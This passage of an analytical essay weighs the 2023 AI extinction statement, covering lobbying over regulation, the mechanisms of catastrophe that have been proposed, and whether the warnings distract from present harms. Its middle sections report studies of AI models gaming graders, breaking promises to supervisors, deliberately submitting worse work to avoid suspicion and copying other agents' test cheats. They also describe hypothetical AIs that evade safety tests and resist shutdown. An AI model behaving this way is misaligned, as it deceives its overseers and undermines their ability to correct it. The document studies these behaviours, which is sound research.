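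Google, Microsoft and Meta also sent lawmakers long letters, but wrote very little about the protections for whistleblowers, according to The Markup (2024). Anthropic took a middle position. After Wiener amended the bill, partly by dropping a proposed state regulator, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter published in part by Fortune (2024) that its benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he still worried about overly broad enforcement. Yet Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, according to The Nation (2024).

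Some of the companies' staff disagreed with them about California's AI bill. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed it in a statement, writing that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" (Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024)). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 1047 is strong evidence against the version of the capture charge in which companies frighten governments into passing heavy rules that only they can afford. The companies had the chance to get such a rule, and most of them fought it. But the bill also supports a different criticism, that signing the statement committed Altman to nothing. He had ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside nuclear war, yet OpenAI opposed a fairly modest law against catastrophes and offered nothing concrete in its place.

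### Preemption and election money

In 2025 the argument moved to whether federal law should override the states' AI laws. OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House asked for relief from state rules for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had opposed the ban in a New York Times essay, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor to SB 1047. SB 53 is now law and requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

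The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic also took opposite sides in the elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who favor strict state regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

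Altman and Amodei both signed the statement, but their companies took different positions on regulation in the years that followed, which would be surprising if the statement had been part of a common plan to shape it. Anthropic may still have a commercial reason for its position, since it markets itself as the careful company and strict rules would suit that reputation. But some people wanted the same law for moral reasons, and Anthropic's commercial motive would be a poor reason to reject it.

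### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), his detailed proposal, would require frontier laboratories to assess their risks, undergo outside testing and accept on-site evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Laboratories might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

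The plan calls for much more than the CAIS sentence did, and some of it would cost Anthropic money. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, still called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

The waiting period is a poor example of regulatory capture because it could shrink a leading company's lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a smaller rival whose weaker model does not yet trigger the rule. If a 75-day wait delays Anthropic's next model by the same amount, its lead falls to about three and a half months. Outside tests and resident evaluators are a better example, because they would cost a smaller company nearly as much. Whether they would protect Anthropic depends on the size at which the law starts to apply to a laboratory, and Sacks's objection would be strong if that threshold were low.

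The charge gets more support from a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico obtained in October. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

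Sacks thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, and the safety advocates thought it wanted too little. Both could be describing regulatory capture, because a company can protect itself with a weak federal law that replaces stronger state ones. The preemption clause is probably the best evidence for the charge against Anthropic, which had opposed the blunter federal ban a year earlier. Its offer to revise the clause counts in its favor, though it made the offer only after the leak.

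Chatbot subscribers made a different complaint when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported that day. A company that slows down alone loses customers to faster rivals, but if all of them slow down together, none runs that risk and each can spend less on improving its product. Such an agreement could hurt customers even if everyone who joined it sincerely feared extinction.

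Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same delay on every company would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

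OpenAI has accepted some delay without a law requiring it. It shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Holding back a product is better evidence of sincerity than signing the statement, although a company might also hold back a deceptive model only because customers would dislike it.

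On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. A year earlier, Brockman had helped fund a campaign against candidates who wanted stricter state rules. That is consistent with the proposal if he objects only to states setting the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who had also signed the 2023 statement, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that companies could easily game that measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

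## Does the extinction warning describe a mechanism of harm?

The CAIS statement names no type of AI system, no cause and no series of events that would lead to extinction. Anyone who wants to limit how capable AI becomes needs some idea of what a system beyond the limit would do. The statement compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, which need no such explanation because most readers know roughly how a virus spreads and what a warhead does to a city.

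The statement doesn't define "AI" either. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that the term can mean a subfield of computer science, the techniques developed in it, or the "magic fairy dust" of marketing copy. Under a broad enough definition, the statement covers software that predicts hospital costs, which isn't going to cause human extinction.

The extinction warning describes no mechanism of harm, so auditors have nothing to test and courts have nobody to question. With face-recognition software, by contrast, an auditor can test for bias, and after a false arrest a court can ask who relied on the software. The warning also makes no prediction about any particular system, so it is hard to say what observation would count against it.

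Timnit Gebru's objection to ascribing agency to a tool applies here too, because doing so hides the people who built and released it.

Hanna and Bender made a more serious charge than vagueness, accusing corporate laboratories of directing regulators' attention to "imaginary scenarios". They called the idea of all-powerful machines going rogue a fantasy. If they are right, the signers left out the mechanism because they had none. CAIS kept the statement to one sentence to attract more signatures, so checking whether the signers had a mechanism in mind requires reading what they published elsewhere.

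### Bengio's route to a rogue AI

Yoshua Bengio described a mechanism of harm in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published eight days before the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarized it, and DW described that summary in its report on the statement, so the explanation was publicly available on the first day.

Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, and perhaps endanger the species. His argument that somebody could build one runs roughly as follows:

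- Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
- A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can.
- Engineers already train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals.
- If those goals did not firmly include human well-being, the system could do enormous harm whenever people got in its way or had something it needed.
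- Nobody knows how to guarantee that the goals would include it.

People might, for example, ask an AI system to fix climate change without saying clearly enough what counts as harm, and it might design a virus that kills much of the population.

He described several ways this could happen. In the simplest, a person who wants to kill on a huge scale builds the system deliberately. He was not hopeful about safeguards, because users had needed only months to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. A company or an army might also build such a system by accident, because a system with a harmless goal can adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing it. Competition could also favor ever more autonomous systems, even if nobody wanted a dangerous one.

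Another route is "wireheading". The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its brain's pleasure centers until it dies of hunger or thirst. An AI that found a way to cheat and collect its reward directly might likewise put keeping the reward above everything else, including instructions not to hurt people.

Bengio acknowledged that all of these steps are hypothetical. He wrote that such systems did not yet exist and conceded, as he later did on Democracy Now!, that it was unclear how a catastrophe would unfold. A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he added that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry.

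The argument's main weakness is that it includes little about how people could defend themselves. By the time one AI could overpower humanity as it was in 2023, people would presumably have other AI systems almost as capable, and could use them to detect engineered viruses or repair hacked networks. The FAQ mentions this possibility, but it works only if those systems are safe, and Bengio's complaint was that nobody knew how to make them safe.

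His argument also conflicts directly with Gebru's. The CAIS newsletter contrasts AI with tools such as toasters and calculators because people often give AI systems goals. An agent in this sense doesn't need consciousness or free will. A chess program counts as an agent because it selects moves that lead toward a win. Calling a system an agent doesn't excuse whoever set its goal.

### Four causes of catastrophe

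In June 2023, three researchers at CAIS published a much longer account. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divided the dangers by cause:

- Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm, for instance with an engineered disease.
- An AI race is competition that pushes companies or armies to skip precautions and hand decisions to machines.
- Organizational risks are accidents and leaks at the laboratories, which the three compared to Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.
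- Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people cannot control.

Human decisions are central to the first three, which partly answers Gebru. In one of the paper's illustrative stories, a company's chief risk officer warns that its next model could help hackers. The other executives overrule the warning, and terrorists use a later model to steal nuclear and biological secrets, so the story has identifiable culprits. The remedies include outside testing, internal audits and legal liability for developers, which an accountability researcher would recognize.

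The evidence for malicious use was also fairly concrete. In 2022 researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have to make and release the chemicals, which is much harder. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues say the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and they fear that AI will bring groups with that aim closer to achieving it.

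### From a boat race to a loss of control

Hanna and Bender called the rogue AI scenario a fantasy, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the most detailed chain of causes.

The chain that ends in a rogue AI begins with "proxy gaming". Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they train a system on something easier to measure, and it does well on the measurement without doing what they wanted. There was good evidence for this by 2023. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. Instead of finishing the race, the program kept circling three targets that it could hit repeatedly, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. The three researchers also used one of the critics' own cases, the hospital algorithm that relied on cost in place of need and identified fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have.

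The next link is "goal drift", in which a system's goals change after people have set them. People often want money at first for what it buys and later for its own sake, and an AI might likewise come to value a means to its goal for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues called this part of their account "the most speculative". Their evidence came from human psychology and history, including Germany in the 1930s, not from AI systems.

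The next mechanism is power-seeking, which follows from instrumental convergence, the idea that even a robot that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. The best evidence was a game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's programs learned to build shelters out of loose objects, although OpenAI rewarded them only for staying hidden. This shows that a system can learn a useful means that nobody rewarded directly, but building a shelter in a game is very different from resisting shutdown. The three called their premises here "plausible but not certain", including the premise that some imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

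A system that sought power would also have to hide that it was doing so. A robot arm trained to grasp a ball, with its success judged by camera, learned to hover between the ball and the lens so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, hid its plans from supposed allies. Both were real cases of misleading behavior, but in narrow settings. The paper warned of a system that would recognize a safety test, pass it and behave differently afterward, as Volkswagen's engines did with emissions tests, but this was conjecture in 2023.

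The paper also describes the loss of control that would follow. In its scenario, people come to depend on the system until shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, and the system then protects its hardware and stops cooperating. It might also copy itself to other data centers, steal money, or hire people to guard it.

The CAIS statement is about the last step, extinction, which gets the least attention. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that power-seeking AI could lead to "human disempowerment", but people without power can still be alive. To cause extinction, the system would also need the means to kill everyone and a reason to do it, or at least no reason not to. Bengio suggested that it might turn most of the planet into computing equipment and destroy humanity incidentally. That is possible, but neither he nor the CAIS researchers had evidence for it.

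Adding links to a chain of events can make a story more persuasive, but it also makes the story less likely. Suppose each of these six links has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then has a probability of about 1.6% (0.5 to the 6th power). Proving the first link would double that to about 3%. Other routes to disaster would raise the total, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says there are several credible and independent ones. With five independent routes at 1.6% each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 7.6%. But the routes may not be independent, because a race between companies could contribute to all of them.

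### Routes through present harms

The year before the statement, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI could contribute to catastrophe without superintelligence, because existing systems could make other disasters worse. They use "risk factor" to mean something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. War between great powers is the usual example.

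One path they describe starts with the software that selects posts on social media. Companies design it to hold people's attention, and false or enraging posts do that well. People exposed to such posts for years trust public institutions less, so when a pandemic worse than COVID-19 arrives, fewer of them accept quarantine or vaccines. Another path starts with rivalry over AI between nuclear states, which raises tension and makes a first strike more likely. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and cause famine, and possibly extinction.

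These accounts meet the critics' standards much better than Bengio's does. Researchers can study a recommendation system today and identify its owner, and the physics of nuclear winter does not depend on AI. The steps in between are weaker. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not estimate how much AI increases the chance of war, and a technology that raised it from 1% to 1.01% would still be a risk factor.

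The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed both the CAIS statement and the FAccT declaration, developed the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change works in a similar way, with individually trivial emissions adding up to a significant total.

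Her example is set in 2040, when fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official information, which makes order harder to restore, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

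Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local problem that quickly became global. The example supports only half of her case, because the pandemic spread quickly but the highly connected world also recovered from it.

She answers the objection that nobody could predict such a complex mix of causes by saying that the complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for early warning signs. She wants a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But she does not say how anyone would set the critical thresholds, and she says that researchers still have to test and refine the hypothesis with simulations.

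The CAIS researchers had made a similar connection in 2023. They wrote that concentrated power, disinformation, cyberattacks and automation were already causing harm, and that AI could worsen each of them until humanity could not recover. They also warned that ignoring present harms "normalizes them". This is much closer to the critics' position than the CAIS statement is, but most of these accounts end in dictatorship or collapse rather than extinction. Those outcomes still count as existential catastrophes under the usual definition, which includes permanent ruin.

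### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Researchers have since tested some of the links that were conjecture in 2023. One concerns what a model learns from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

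*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader rather than the users.

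They put this information into the training because a capable model might recognize it as a test if it appeared in the instructions. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

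The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew as the run went on. The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way round. The model broke its promise at these rates:

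| Snapshot | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one case the late snapshot's written reasoning included "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and the snapshot then used the tool. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

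This is evidence for part of the link that the robot arm example supported only weakly. If a model is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, passing an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which a version of its Mythos model obtained answers it was not supposed to have, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

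The o3 result has important limits. OpenAI had not given these snapshots the safety training that a released model gets, and the researchers make claims only about the kinds of task they tested. The increase was also smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any invented documents, so only the documents that said the grader rewarded honesty made a difference. They made the model much more honest, which is hopeful for anyone who can build a good grader.

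Someone who agrees with Hanna and Bender that language models understand nothing could still accept these numbers. Højmark and colleagues write about the model's "beliefs", but they measured how its behavior changed after different training.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Hendrycks and colleagues speculated in 2023 that AI agents might imitate each other and develop goals that nobody gave them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents imitate each other, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

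Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behavior depended heavily on what it could see of other agents' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

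Catching the cheat helped, but about a third of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted a single cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Cheating could also start without a planted example. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

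The habit did not last well. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

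Vaid's agents copied behavior that their surroundings seemed to permit. Their goals did not change, since the experiments involved no further training. The result supports goal drift only weakly, but it better supports Kasirzadeh's scenario, which depends on small failures spreading from one system to the next. It also suggests an ordinary remedy, which is to accept an agent's work only after it passes tests the agent can't see.

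### From cheating on a test to killing everyone

The o3 and agent experiments leave most of the chain untested. Neither shows a model that keeps pursuing its own goal when no grader is involved. A model that optimizes only for its score might just cut corners and lie about it. To become the rogue AI that the signers warned about, it would have to seek power well beyond what its task required, then keep that power from people using other AI systems to take it back. Breaking a promise about a file-editing tool is evidence that a model will deceive a supervisor, but it doesn't show that the model could overcome a supervisor's attempts to stop it.

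The argument about malicious use needs fewer of these steps, because a person supplies the goal, but it lacks evidence that AI could help a small group make a disease capable of killing everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death's toll at 200 million deaths, equivalent to four billion today, which would leave about half of humanity alive. An engineered disease might be worse, but the CAIS researchers did not show that any disease could reach every isolated island and research station.

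No experiment can test that last step directly, so evidence for it must come from modeling and history. Researchers can test the earlier steps, and the results can count against the signers' position. For example, the early o3 snapshot changed its behavior only slightly in response to the grader's supposed criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat.

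## Did the warning draw attention away from present harms?

Many critics thought the CAIS statement did harm by pulling people away from more useful work. This distraction argument is about the statement's effects, which could be harmful even if the warning is accurate, so researchers can test it without settling whether AI could kill everyone.

### "A misdirection of public attention"

In the week of the statement, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face called it "a misdirection of public attention away from what matters" in VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*. She thought the important questions were whether companies had consent to use people's data, whether their systems were legal, and how much false information those systems produced. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and Mozilla fellow, said in June that the "sci-fi narrative" about AI "distracts us from those tractable areas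 that we could start working on today". She had already asked on Twitter why anything needed to be an existential risk "in order to matter".

The editors of *Nature* took the same side that month in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors objected that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also objected that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

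In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Jenna Burrell (2023), the research director of Data & Society, linked the CAIS statement to technologists' older fixation on a future "just around the corner", which Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell had described in a 2010 book. Dourish and Bell thought this fixation distracted people from the present and excused technologists from responsibility for it. To Burrell, the statement seemed intended to drown out other priorities.

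Some company leaders used the argument too. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI start-up Cohere, complained that fears of extinction were distracting people from "real risks with this technology", Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said much the same before the British government's AI summit that November. Their complaints count against the view that the distraction served the industry as a whole, since Gomez and Clegg evidently did not welcome it. Luccioni's version avoids this problem because she was talking about "companies like Open AI".

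The argument still appears in recent work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) credits Meredith Whittaker and the social theorist Shoshana Zuboff with the view that stories of a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. Extinction returned to the news in September 2026, as AI companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Benthall (2026) then objected again, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, that the likelier losses were "much more mundane".

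Dylan Baker of DAIR told Popular Science that the warnings distracted both the public and regulators. The claim about regulators is more plausible. A voter can worry about extinction and wrongful arrests at the same time, but a committee has time for only so many hearings, so a hearing on extinction can displace one on wrongful arrests.

### Ten hearings and no more

Few critics explained how the distraction would happen. An exception was *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of three computer scientists at Montreal universities and a vice president at Google. They started from the premise that resources are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger at once, and money goes to whatever society calls a priority. Attention is limited too, and it tends to collect on one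 subject because people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

Richards and colleagues compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity. Governments spend little on preventing a strike because it is improbable and because a major effort would take resources from more pressing problems such as climate change. Richards and colleagues were happy for some research on extinction to continue, but they thought that making the risk a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and money from AI's effects on workers and privacy and from its biased decisions.

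"Necessarily" is too strong, because if total attention is limited, some subject must get less of it, but that subject need not be present harms. A legislature that adds a hearing on extinction might drop one on face recognition, or one on farm subsidies. Richards and colleagues themselves expected the new priority to distract people from climate change, nuclear war and migration. The more attention is taken from those subjects, the less is taken from present harms. Governments' total attention to AI was also growing quickly in 2023, and if the two kinds of harm have common causes, as Brauner and Chan argued, some of the same hearings would address both.

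Their more persuasive point is that limits on the open release of models, which make sense if the fear is an autonomous system spreading across networks, could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. This conflict between remedies would remain even if legislators had unlimited time, so it is not really a distraction.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a related problem in which policymakers come to accept as given an assumption that AGI will exist with some probability, which then constrains all their other choices. AlgorithmWatch argues that whether to build AGI should itself be one of those choices. A ministry could make this mistake without spending any less time on present harms, so measuring that time would not reveal the problem.

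### The argument in two premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the newspaper versions of the argument into a formal one:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
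2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI.

If both premises are true, talk of extinction does distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues therefore asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from addressing present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warning for both the money and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were powerful before the warning, and tobacco and energy executives dominated earlier debates while playing down risks. Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies still attend to present harms, noting that Google took an image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. On lawmaking, they point to California,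 where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content in the same year he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede that "some" distraction is possible. For example, a person worried about present harms might want developers to clean bias and abuse out of training data, while a person worried about extinction might consider that useless. Abstract talk about future systems could also distract people, they accept, if it explicitly played down current harms.

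Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's argument, and parts of it are weak. Google's embarrassment over some pictures is little evidence of what companies ask of lawmakers, and OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act fits the critics' account better. The California example is also out of date, since Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on the most advanced models, in 2025.

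The larger problem is that the reconstruction omits scarce attention, the only causal explanation critics had offered. Its first premise is also true only if all four effects occur, although a critic needs just one of them to be real and harmful. For example, a critic could give up the claims about investment and executives and still hold that politicians spent their time on the wrong bills.

### Headlines shown to 10,800 people

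The best evidence about the public comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran between February and June 2024. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

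Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

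Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: capability (whether AI would or could cause the outcome), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower than people who read nothing.

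The headlines did make people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
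| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four values below 0.05, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

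Six of the seven effects go against the distraction argument, though only the first is statistically significant. The exception, which deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, came from the second study. People who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce this result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the second study but not a small one. The third study had no British participants, so it could not check whether the fall occurred mostly among British people.

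Participants in the third study thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Either they did not think extinction was much worse than job losses or misinformation, or a scale from one to ten was a poor way to measure the difference.

The design limits what the experiments can establish. Participants read five headlines once, whereas in 2023 the warnings filled the news for weeks. By 2024 many participants had presumably heard the warnings already, including those in the group that read nothing. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give every one a nine without having to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and measured support for AI policies in the earlier studies, but they tested the distraction hypothesis on the three ratings.

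Hoes described the result carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. That seems right as a claim about public opinion.

### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues also relied on an analysis from late 2023 that looked for distraction outside the laboratory. The analyst worked in AI governance, felt closer to the people worried about extinction, and said so. One part of it used Google searches since January 2022. News about AI in general can raise searches for extinction and for bias together, so the analyst used a statistical model to separate general interest in AI from interest in extinction, then estimated what the latter did to searches for other topics. The table gives the estimates in standard deviations,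 a measure of how much each topic's searches normally vary:

| Search topic | Effect of a one-unit rise in interest in extinction | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.3 is modest, about enough to move a topic from its 50th percentile to its 62nd. Most of the 14 topics in the full analysis, including algorithmic bias, showed no effect distinguishable from zero. The negative estimate for copyright is the best support for the critics, but searches for copyright rose overall, and people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

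The analyst called this weak evidence because the model only works if nothing else affects searches for both extinction and the other topic. A newspaper article quoting Bender against the CAIS statement, for example, would raise searches for both at once. The data on Twitter followers has the same problem. Critics gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, but some of those new followers may have come to hear about extinction, even if only to hear it dismissed. A critic could gain followers by rebutting extinction claims and still have less time to talk about present harms such as those in housing.

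Grants are better evidence, because an organization can spend them on present harms regardless of what newspapers cover. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

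Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these grants before the statement. We also can't know how much they would have given without it. But given these figures, it is hard to believe that concern about extinction was depriving these organizations of money in 2023. Much of the money for extinction research came from other donors, such as Open Philanthropy, who were unlikely to have given it to DAIR instead.

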